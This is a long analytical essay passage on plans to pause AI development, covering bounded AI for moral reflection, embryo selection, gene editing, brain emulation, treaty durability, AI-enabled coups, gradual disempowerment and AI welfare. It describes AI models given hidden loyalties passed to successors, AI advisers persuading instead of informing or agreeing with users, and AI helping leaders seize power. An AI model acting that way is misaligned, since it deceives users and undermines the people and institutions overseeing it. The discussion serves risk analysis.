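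Abandoning the reflection might not leave people free to choose their future either. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses how competitive pressure could push the world into outcomes that nobody wants. It considers world government, strong global coordination and a lasting advantage for defenders as ways to prevent this. A lasting defensive advantage might need much less central control than the other two, but people can't simply decide that defence will be easier than attack.

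Larks worries that people would reason badly in a world without pressure. People who misunderstand reality suffer for it in war and commerce, whereas in a static world an idea can spread just because it is fun to believe or because its followers shame everyone else. If the economy stops growing, people can get richer only at each other's expense, so they use moral arguments to fight over resources. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, also doubts that people can do moral philosophy in a vacuum.

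Free migration might provide a reality check, but Larks gives an example where it would mislead. A pleasant society that has no children could attract people from a slightly less happy one that raises them. Migration figures would make the childless society look better, even though it couldn't survive without the other.

Larks admits to assuming a harsh version of the plan, with little or no growth. How fair this is depends on how long the reflection lasts. At 1% annual growth, the economy would be about 20 times larger after 300 years, which seems possible within the solar system, but more than 10^43 times larger after 10,000 years, which does not. A reflection of a few centuries could therefore keep ordinary commerce, science and experiments in living, while one of ten millennia would eventually become the stagnant world that Larks fears.

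### What bounded AI could contribute

Bounded AI can already help with the parts of reflection that people can check. A forecasting system could estimate how a new voting rule would affect turnout, and researchers could compare the estimate with the actual turnout. Another system could search an argument for hidden assumptions or contradictions. A third could model how a society that banned inheritance might develop over fifty years, though there would be few real cases to test the model against.

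In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog says that today's models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates and somewhat worse than PhD students. The essay gives roughly 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and describes two ways to try to build them.

In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the graders' own conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Small errors could build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of selecting better reasoning and not just more impressive prose, the chance that ten generations all do so is only about 60%.

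The other method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test these AIs on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones about ethics. Shulman's version uses superintelligences, but people could start with weaker systems during a stable period. The last step is the weak point, because rules that predict elections well might be useless for ethics, where the right answer could depend on starting with the right intuitions.

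Both methods treat agreement between different AIs as evidence that they are right. This works only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three AIs misses a flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases, but if they learned the same blind spots from the same data, they all miss it in 20%. Shared blind spots are also a problem for public debate. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks moral progress depends on many people with different blind spots correcting each other, and fears that a few very prolific AIs with similar views could dominate the debate. Competition could make this worse if companies win customers by building assistants that agree with their users.

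### Telling better judgement from persuasion

People who change their minds after talking to an AI may have learned something, or the AI may just be persuasive. Wei Dai thinks that a safe AI adviser would need to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and that nobody has shown how to do this without solving hard philosophical problems. Shah agreed that preventing deliberate manipulation needs more work, but thought cautious overseers could tell an AI to avoid accidentally corrupting their values.

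The same reader who worried about prolific AIs offered an analogy with factoring a huge number. One stranger suggests a factor that you had missed, and you confirm it by division. Another hypnotises you into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. Both change your mind, but you can check a factorisation by multiplying. Ethics has no equivalent check, so researchers would have to rely on indirect tests:

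- They could secretly assign an assistant a side to argue. If it moves 30% of people towards whichever side it gets, its skill is probably doing more than the evidence.
- They could plant errors in arguments and count how many people find with and without the assistant. Good assistance should help people catch mistakes, including the assistant's own.
- They could give two groups the same material in a different order. If the groups reach opposite conclusions, neither conclusion deserves much trust.
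- They could ask people again after six months without the assistant, once they have heard the best case for the other side.

An AI could pass all four tests and still lead people to a false moral view. The tests also become less useful as AI improves, because human judges have to understand the arguments. In an interview, Forethought and Bentham's Bulldog discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. If they couldn't, better AI advice alone would not make them ready to decide about a sovereign, and they might also have to improve their own abilities.

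## Raising human ability: enhancement and brain emulation

If people can't tell whether an AI's philosophy or alignment research is any good, more AI advice won't prepare them to launch a sovereign. They could use the stable period to become better judges. Proposed methods include choosing or editing genes, connecting brains to computers, and whole brain emulation (also called uploading), which runs a scanned human brain as software. One of these already works in a small way, but the others may take longer than any pause is likely to last.

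### Why MIRI wants smarter people first

In a January 2024 post about the strategy it had adopted in 2023, MIRI said that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted researchers to enhance human intelligence first, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. Other MIRI staff had varying degrees of hope for this.

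It is also much easier to tell whether an enhancement has worked than whether it has become safe to resume work on smarter-than-human AI, which regulators would struggle to decide. MIRI expected enhancement to be far less risky as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller argument in *Why would making humans smarter help*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that alignment is solvable, but that people are nowhere near a solution and can't reliably tell when they have one. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept feeling close to making gold and mistook that feeling for knowing how. Researchers can usually correct such mistakes by experimenting, but if an attempt to align a superintelligence fails, there may be nobody left to try again.

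Advocates of human enhancement don't expect AI to solve the problem for us, because an AI that could do what the best human researchers can't would be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its proposals. Humans come "pre-aligned", because even the smartest have the same basic social motives as everyone else. People a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might even reach the point where every idea they expected to work did. They would only need to be able enough to design a safe superintelligence, not superintelligent themselves.

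History gives some reason to doubt that enhancing people's ability would guarantee good judgement about their own ideas. Isaac Newton, one of the ablest scientists who ever lived, spent years on alchemy. Einstein, whom Yudkowsky and Soares admire for working out general relativity from very little evidence, spent about three decades on a unified field theory that failed. Enhancement beyond their level might guarantee such judgement, but nobody has yet been enhanced that far.

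Yudkowsky is still pessimistic about ordinary researchers. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate from August 2026 in which he said that aligning a superintelligence was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed. If Irving is right, a stable period would be better spent on ordinary alignment research, with enhancement as a useful extra.

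In either case, enhancement can't replace the first stage. Yudkowsky and Soares think a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and the researchers would not have that long during a race between AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares are also far from certain that enhancement would work, but they recommend it as the most promising of several options that deserve investment. They are happy to work for an AI shutdown alongside people who would ban enhancement.

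### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital gives a much more dramatic example of what enhancement might achieve. The operators of a behaviorist genie, which knows very little about human minds, order it to build a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. They use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. Arbital counts this as a pivotal act because it would greatly improve humanity's chances, even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment.

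In one calendar month, each of them would live through 10,000 months, or about 833 years. Together they would do nearly 42,000 years of work.

The rest of the world would still run at normal speed. If someone outside took a minute to answer their question, the wait would feel like a week to them. An AI training run that takes a day would feel like 27 years. They could make great progress in mathematics and theory, but they would learn very slowly from experiments on large AI systems.

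The example also assumes that the copies remain accurate for centuries. If a small fault in the emulation gave each researcher a 0.1% chance of a serious mental breakdown per subjective year, more than half would have broken down by the end of the first month.

Even a perfect copy might not stay sane. Nobody has lived much past 120, so nobody knows what 833 years of memories would do to a human mind, or what it would be like to spend that long with the same 49 colleagues. The operators could restart everyone from a saved copy every ten subjective years, but the researchers would lose whatever they hadn't written down, and if emulations are conscious, each restart might amount to killing fifty people.

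Supervision would be difficult too. The researchers would live through nine years while the operators slept for eight hours. By the end of the month, their old lives would be more than 800 years behind them. They might still want what they wanted when they volunteered, but the operators would have to take this largely on trust.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical analysis from 2026, puts the limit for emulations on conventional hardware at about five times normal speed. At normal speed, an emulation has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond, and all its chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At 100 times normal speed, each step would have to take a microsecond, which is about how long it takes to send a single message between chips.

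The same analysis estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 H100-equivalents, mainly to hold several petabytes of data about its synapses, the connections between neurons. Fifty emulations would need a million H100-equivalents and cost about $2 million an hour to run at current cloud prices. At five times normal speed, they would do as much work as 250 ordinary researchers, who would cost about one-fortieth as much. The emulations would also need 167 calendar years to live through 833 subjective years. An AI that can design nanotechnology might build much faster hardware, but a project with such an AI would already have passed most of the danger that a two-stage plan is meant to postpone.

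Emulation would also complicate inspections. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in the MIRI researchers' draft agreement in about a day and a half, so inspectors would have to check that it was running an emulation and not training an AI.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method on sale today. A clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up the small estimated effects of very many genetic variants. The parents use the scores to decide which embryo to implant. Selection only picks a favourable combination of genes from those the parents could have had anyway, without changing any genes.

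The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

*gain* = *i* × 15 × *r* × √½

Here *i* is how many standard deviations above the average the best embryo's score should be, about 1.54 for the best of ten. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r* is the correlation between the score and intelligence. The √½ is there because the genetic variance among siblings is only half that of the whole population, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains.

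If the score explains 10% of the variance in intelligence, *r* is √0.1, or about 0.316. The gain is then 1.54 × 15 × 0.316 × 0.707, or about 5 points.

Scores that predict well in the general population can partly reflect advantages that whole families share, such as wealth. Embryos from the same parents would share these advantages, so researchers also need to compare siblings. The best published figures come from the developers of a commercial score, who tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the US. After they corrected for the unreliability of short intelligence tests, the effect among siblings was equivalent to an *r* of about 0.45, or 20% of the variance instead of 10%. This raises the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 7 IQ points. Without the correction, the British sample gives an *r* of 0.355 and a gain of almost 6 points.

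Outsiders can't fully check this result because the developers keep their method secret. One of the three reviewers of their paper strongly recommended rejecting it unless they disclosed the details. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* reports that, in a different study, about half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families. If the commercial score lost half its effect among siblings, the gain would be nearer 4 points than 7.

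Progress has still been substantial. *Embryo selection*, an online cost-benefit analysis, calculated that using the best genetic score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. It put the ceiling for this kind of score at about 9 points, based on the genetic data then available.

Several things reduce the gain in practice. Many couples get fewer than ten embryos, and some embryos fail to implant. The commercial score was built mostly on data from people of European ancestry and works less well for others. Its effect was 66% as large among African Americans and 59% as large among East Asian Americans, which would cut a 7-point gain to between 4 and 5. Parents also have other priorities, and in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ*, Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight discusses why most don't simply choose the embryo with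 the highest predicted IQ.

Eggs and sperm grown from ordinary cells would give parents many more embryos to choose from, but the benefit rises slowly with the number of embryos. With an *r* of 0.45, the best of 100 embryos would gain about 12 IQ points, and the best of 1,000 about 15. Neither gain would bring a typical child to Einstein's level. Still, a small average gain would greatly increase the number of exceptional people. If every child gained 7 points, the share above 145 would rise from about 0.13% to about 0.6%. But that would require almost everyone to use IVF, and IQ tests don't measure the ability to know when one is wrong, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares most want.

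The law differs between countries. Several US companies sell these scores, but Australian companies don't. Nucleus Genomics, one of the US companies, put up posters in New York with the slogan "Have your best baby", according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child*. Bioethicist Daphne Martschenko and sociologist Sam Trejo call the technology dangerously underregulated in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026).

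Children take time to grow up, which is the main problem for a two-stage plan. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* says the first baby chosen with a polygenic score was announced in 2021, so that child won't be 25 until the mid-2040s. These children will also choose their own careers. If 1% of them went into alignment research, 100,000 would have to grow up to produce 1,000 researchers.

### Editing genes and connecting brains to computers

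Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, so the change reaches every cell of the child's body and passes to later generations. It could do far more than selection because it isn't limited to the variants the parents have. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post thought advanced reproductive genetics could very probably add 2 standard deviations (30 IQ points), and fairly probably 3 to 6, and that this could work within one generation.

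Those larger numbers hold only if hundreds of small genetic effects keep adding up far beyond the range anybody has observed. They may not, since a change that helps an average brain might do nothing for one that already has 200 other helpful changes. Engineers would also need to know which variants cause higher intelligence and which merely tend to occur alongside the causes. Each additional edit also risks damaging the embryo.

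The technology for making many edits at once isn't ready. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Anomaly says it "may be quite a few years away". Anomaly's company sells embryo selection, which competes with editing, but independent scientists have generally been cautious too.

The law is a larger obstacle. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries ban the practice, and since 2015 the US Congress has used spending laws to stop regulators from considering trials. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discusses germline engineering as an example of technological restraint, alongside nuclear and chemical weapons. That restraint is a precedent for the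 pause MIRI wants, but it also blocks one of the most powerful ways to use the pause. If governments lifted their bans and development then took 10 to 20 years, the first resulting children would reach age 25 between 35 and 45 years after the bans ended.

Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The editing machinery would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps out most large molecules, and then reach billions of neurons without causing serious errors. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for one of the child's own mutations, but that drug corrected a single mutation in the liver, which drugs reach easily. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and many of them probably act while the brain is developing, so changing them in adulthood may be too late.

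Nobody can reliably predict when gene editing could enhance adults. One proponent who had published a plan for it now says the plan was far too optimistic and would need big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. This person still thinks the research is worthwhile, but expects germline engineering to work first, probably within a couple of decades. Regulators would have to approve any adult treatment, and they would probably accept much less risk for a healthy volunteer than for a dying patient.

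Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes or other sensors to read brain activity, and some can also stimulate the brain. Existing implants restore lost abilities by letting paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but this isn't evidence that an implant can raise intelligence. The best electrical probes record several thousand neurons at a time, roughly one in ten million of those in a human brain.

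A faster connection may not help much anyway. People can already read an AI's answer much faster than they can work out whether it is correct. If the thinking happens in the connected computer, it is AI, and the capability ceiling applies to it. Another reader of the launch post asked whether implants that raised ability by 3 or 4 standard deviations would transform the whole scenario. A co-author replied that they probably would, but didn't expect implants to raise ability that much.

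### How close brain emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. The report gives the example of a chatbot trained on someone's diary. The chatbot might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

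To build a brain emulation, researchers have to record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, map its structure after death, and combine both in a working model. Mapping has advanced furthest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the nematode worm *C. elegans* and several adult fruit flies, and they have scanned whole brains of young zebrafish. They have reduced the cost of mapping each neuron from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

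Recording brain activity is harder. Scientists can watch activity in almost all of a young zebrafish's brain and in about a million neurons of a mouse's cortex, but the method is too slow to catch each electrical spike. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. As a result, models often have the right connections, but researchers have to guess how strongly each one acts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

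In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fruit fly neurons to a simulated body, which could walk, turn and groom its antennae. The model can't form memories because it has no rules for how its connections change, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September, Google and the research centre HHMI Janelia announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, 2026). The map includes more than 166,000 neurons (TechSpot, *Google mapped a fly's nervous system*, 2026).

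Within days, people had posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies" in *Are flies playing Beat Saber* (Mineault, 2026). Most of the demonstrations Mineault could examine had no full loop from sensation to movement. The system in one, based on the rhythm game Beat Saber, was trained so heavily on a single song that it hardly used its visual input and could not play other songs.

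The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that, for small animals with fewer than a million neurons, scientists might capture everything relevant about the brain within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Compared with a fly, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons and a human about a million times as many. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, quotes a 2023 estimate that mapping a single mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images, plus $7–21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing of each neuron. Experts needed 3.5 hours per neuron to check a small piece of human brain. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. This checking is a good job for task-limited AI, since tracing cells in images requires no knowledge of politics or persuasion.

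AI can't remove the other obstacles so easily. Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so a volunteer has to die, and if the scan missed a chemical that turns out to matter, the same brain can't be scanned again. An emulated researcher also needs synapses that change in order to learn. With fixed synapses, it might behave plausibly for a few minutes, then fail to remember the start of the conversation. But nobody can watch individual synapses change over days in an intact brain at the resolution required.

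Getting the learning rules slightly wrong could be worse than leaving them out. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all alter memory or mood through small chemical changes, so an inaccurate copy might behave like a person on an unknown drug. According to the sceptical analysis, uploading could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Testing would be slow because some faults might appear only after months.

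The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as inevitable but likely a few decades away. According to the sceptical analysis, it almost certainly won't arrive before AGI. Even with AGI's help, it would take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year, because people or robots would still have to slice, treat and photograph tissue, and practise on mice first.

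So emulation would come quickly only in a world that already has very capable AI. Under a shutdown like Plan S, researchers would not have that help. Under Plan A, they would have expert-level AIs, but those AIs could work on alignment themselves at far lower cost. Emulations would then be useful mainly to people who trust a copied human more than any AI. The sceptical analysis questions even that preference, because engineers can design and test an AI's mind in ways they can't with a brain. That argument is weaker if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody understands what goes on inside today's AIs.

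### Power, changing values and unequal access

Enhanced people might take power for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a reasonable worry but expect it to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their abilities rise slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. The first condition offers weak protection, because ambitious people can act altruistic for years. A slow increase protects better, because it gives others time to notice a problem and stop the enhancement.

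The size of the increase also matters. One critic of uploading argues that even the nicest human could accidentally wipe out everyone else after millions of subjective years with superhuman powers. Another participant in the discussion proposed uploading many people with different values and raising their abilities gradually, so that none gets far ahead. The critic replied that the uploads would still be much smarter than the people trying to control them. This objection is serious for uploads who become superintelligent, but it hardly applies to a child with 7 extra IQ points.

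With emulations, the greater danger may come from the hardware's owner. An owner could run hundreds of copies of the most obedient researcher and reset any copy that objected. An institution could require several governments to approve each new copy, and inspectors could check compliance by counting chips, at least while one emulation needs 20,000 of them. The emulated researchers would also need a way to complain to an outsider without the owner's permission.

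Values can change without anyone seizing power. A much smarter person might come to see ordinary people's wishes as confused, and might be right about some of them. Ordinary people couldn't easily tell whether that person's judgement had improved or their values had drifted, which is the same difficulty they would have with AI advice. They could limit the damage by asking enhanced researchers for proofs and designs that others can check, and by leaving the choice of goals to a wider public.

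Research on brains might also speed up unsafe AI. The sceptical analysis estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress. A large programme during a long pause could have a greater effect. The rules by which synapses learn are the main thing missing from emulations and also what an AI developer would most like to copy.

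The brain may also be a very efficient computer. A central estimate is that its mental work requires 10^15 operations per second. About 15 H100s could perform that many at the speed the sceptical analysis uses, and the MIRI researchers' draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. If neuroscientists discovered and published the brain's learning method, a covert project might not need a data centre. Governments could restrict results about learning rules while letting laboratories collect brain scans openly, but this would slow the research that emulation needs most.

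Access is likely to be unequal at first. Martschenko and Trejo warn of a division into genetic haves and have-nots. Public funding could make embryo selection free, as it already does for IVF in some countries, but it wouldn't make a genetic score built on European data work equally well for everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their plan only requires enhancing a research team. But producing that team through embryo selection would require many thousands of families to take part, and they would want it for their own children's sake. A pause that let only rich countries use embryo selection might also lose other countries' support.

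### Will a pause last that long?

The table shows the chance that a pause would last through each rough waiting time. The 3.5% yearly failure rate comes from the six arms control treaties, and the 1% rate represents a much more durable agreement.

| Route | Wait until the first enhanced researchers | Chance the pause lasts at 3.5% a year | Chance at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, starting now | About 25 years | 42% | 78% |
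| Germline editing, after 10–20 years of development | 35–45 years | 21–29% | 64–70% |
| Brain emulation without AGI | Perhaps 30–50 years | 17–35% | 61–74% |
| Brain emulation with AGI | 1–2 years after AGI | 93–97% | 98–99% |

The researchers then need time to do the work. If that takes another ten years, the chance for embryo selection would fall to 29% at the higher failure rate and 70% at the lower one. A pause of about ten years, as in Plan A, would end before any child conceived during it finished primary school.

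For this reason, some supporters of uploading want to build the field now, so trained people are ready when a pause begins. According to the sceptical analysis, this would probably gain little, because AI would redo most of the work better. Everything the field achieves before AGI would shorten the later work by an estimated three months at most. That estimate doesn't apply to a pause that begins before AGI. Without AGI to redo the work, ten years of preparation could save closer to ten years, and experiments on flies and fish would show much sooner whether emulation can work at all.

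## What the waiting period commits people to

Waiting for the first enhanced researchers would take 25 years or more, and even Plan A's deal lasts over a decade. In that time, governments will build inspection agencies, companies will hand work to AI systems, and somebody will hold the authority to instruct those systems. Some people will also die who might have been saved by faster progress. All this can happen without anyone choosing it, and some of it could settle whether to build a sovereign superintelligence before anyone considers the question.

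Whether people can reverse such a commitment depends less on the law than on what they could do in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back, so dependence alone doesn't qualify. But a parliament's legal right to switch off an AI is of little use if the country can no longer run without it.

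### Controls on chips and research

A government can stop inspecting data centres at any time, but the agencies and records it created for the inspections tend to survive. Britain issued identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure and kept them until 1952, by which time officials had found many other uses for the records. Tax offices, police forces and companies curious about their rivals might similarly want to use a register of AI chips.

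Controls on research would be more intrusive. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, doubts that a taboo could slow AI progress tenfold, as it does in the Plan S story. The reviewer expects that such a slowdown would require "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because the line between permitted and forbidden work is much fuzzier than for human cloning. For example, a method that speeds up weather forecasts might also make AI training cheaper, and somebody would have to read the work to find out. This surveillance would be far less extreme than Bostrom's freedom tags, but a state that can read every scientist's drafts can also use them to find its critics.

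A research ban is also slow to undo, because skills fade. In the 2000s, the US needed more of a classified material for its nuclear warheads. The old plant had closed and most of the staff had left, so engineers spent years relearning how to make the material. After a 20-year ban on AI research, there might be few people able to judge a proposed sovereign superintelligence, while researchers on a covert project would have kept their skills.

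Plan A has the opposite problem, since computing power keeps growing. The review discusses researcher Tom Davidson's concern about this hardware, which he compares to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed, the hardware could fuel an intelligence explosion that a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented. The reviewer answers that alignment knowledge also accumulates and may matter more than the speed of the explosion. This answer is more convincing if the knowledge carries over to whatever new methods the racing companies adopt.

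In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who appears to have worked on the plan's forecasts estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040. Over 11 years, that works out to about 6% a year, nearly twice the failure rate of the six arms control treaties.

### The people who give the orders

Arbital points out that a task-limited system tempts its users for as long as they use it. A longer wait therefore means more risk. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that whoever gives the orders seizes power, the chance is about 5% over ten years and 22% over fifty. Choosing careful people at the start helps only until successors replace them.

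The AI may also make the temptation to seize power more concrete. The AI Futures Project expects that aligned superintelligences would give their project's leaders lists of options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. A bounded system would have less to offer, but if it were a brilliant strategist and a president asked it how to make sure of winning the next election, it might suggest things no human adviser would dare to propose.

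Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why this power would be unlike that of earlier rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and enough of them can refuse. Advanced AI could replace them all, which creates three dangers:

- An AI workforce might be loyal to one leader. Under pressure from a foreign threat, an army could buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on what to do when the two conflict.
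- AI systems might have secret loyalties. A chief executive whose AIs have replaced the company's engineers could order them to give the next models a hidden allegiance. Those models could pass it on to their successors, until some of them controlled weapons.
- A few people might have sole access to the best AI for designing weapons, hacking and planning. They might not need to defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

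Solving alignment doesn't remove these dangers, because an AI can be perfectly aligned with a would-be dictator. Limiting an AI's tasks doesn't remove them either. "List the officers who would object", "disable these radios" and "guard this building until Friday" are all limited tasks, but together they could amount to a coup.

The risk of a power grab depends heavily on the capability ceiling. Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power. A ceiling near the MIRI researchers' limits would rule out most such AI, whereas Plan A would pause development at about the dangerous level. Plan A's open publication makes secret loyalties and sole access less likely, but it does little to stop a head of state from openly buying robots from five companies and having them all obey the same person.

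Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that independent groups audit them, and that nobody be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup alone. These measures, like legal limits on interim rulers, have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup, because after a successful one, strikes would not hurt a government that needs no workers, and AI systems could go on pursuing the ruler's goals indefinitely.

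### Living off systems at the ceiling

In Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, compared with roughly 60% of American adults today. According to 80,000 Hours, the economy grows by about 85% a year. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote in which the average person becomes about 200 times richer over the 2030s.

People without jobs live on a citizens' dividend. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for rapidly falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy growing by 85% a year would become only 3.4 times as large. Either the dividend is a fast-growing share of output or the two figures are adjusted for prices in very different ways. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a different figure, $45,000 in 2032, so the exact amounts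 shouldn't be relied on much.

Many economists expect far less growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and consider 4–5% more reasonable, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which growth reaches 15% by 2030 and workers' share of income falls by a quarter, from 60% to 45%. People could therefore come to depend on AI even if growth is far below Plan A's.

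This dependence could weaken people's influence even if no AI seeks power and nobody launches a sovereign or stages a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states have always needed human labour. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, a government loses much of its incentive to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from this can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for people to resist.

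Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less say over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford basics such as land and energy. A citizens' dividend protects against the absolute kind for as long as the government pays it, but does much less to prevent the relative kind.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares governments that live on AI revenue with those that live on oil. It claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies are still a useful comparison, because their citizens receive generous benefits and have little say in government. Norway also became rich from oil but stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions when it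 found oil. This suggests that citizens should secure their rights before the AI money arrives.

The disempowerment argument has drawn two main replies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal for holding AI agents legally liable, answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true at the start, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes may matter less over time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A capability ceiling would be such an interruption, and it would give institutions time to adapt. However, companies could spend decades installing existing systems. The 80,000 Hours summary predicts that AI frozen at today's level would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did.

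Dependence on machines gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts, because people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. If hospitals stopped training surgeons in 2035 and a surgical career lasts 35 years, about half the surgeons would have retired by the early 2050s, and the rest would be out of practice.

Giving people property instead of payments would help somewhat. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that citizens have more control if they own capital, individually or through a public fund that votes its shares, than if they receive a basic income. In an extreme version, each citizen owns some machines and has a kill switch for them. Governments could still seize the property, but they would have to defeat millions of owners instead of cancelling one payment.

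### Lives lost to the delay

Nobody knows how many of the world's 62 million annual deaths faster AI progress could prevent. Cancer causes about 10 million of them, so if the waiting period delayed a complete cure by two years, roughly 20 million more people would die.

Defenders of a two-stage plan usually reply that it doesn't stop medical progress. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and said that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits. Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035 under Plan A, and thinks going faster would lead to catastrophe rather than an earlier cure. He still takes the general worry about slowing technology seriously, because he considers holding it back one of the worst bets in history.

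A rough comparison shows how much bounded AI matters. Without progress, about 620 million people would die in ten years. Suppose a successful sovereign would prevent 90% of those deaths from the first day, while bounded AI would prevent none in the first year, 5% in the second, 10% in the third and so on. The sovereign would then save about 420 million more people over the decade, or around 5% of everyone alive. In lives alone, waiting is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction at launch by more than about five percentage points. If bounded AI prevented no deaths, the threshold would be nearly seven points.

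This comparison favours the sovereign because it leaves out the time a sovereign would also need for experiments, manufacturing and probably trials in patients. It also omits the extra years each survivor would gain, which Bostrom's model includes and which can favour an earlier launch. The comparison also depends on the capability ceiling. Under Plan A, expert-level AIs could work on every disease at once, but a shutdown would leave medicine with today's models and whatever narrow tools the rules still allow.

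### The AI systems themselves

AI systems may have interests of their own, though nobody knows how to find out whether they do. If they do, the stable period would also commit people to restraining them for a long time. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025), in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, note that many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if people used them on humans or animals. For example, developers confine AI systems, deceive them in tests, monitor them, alter them and delete them. The paper concludes that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong.

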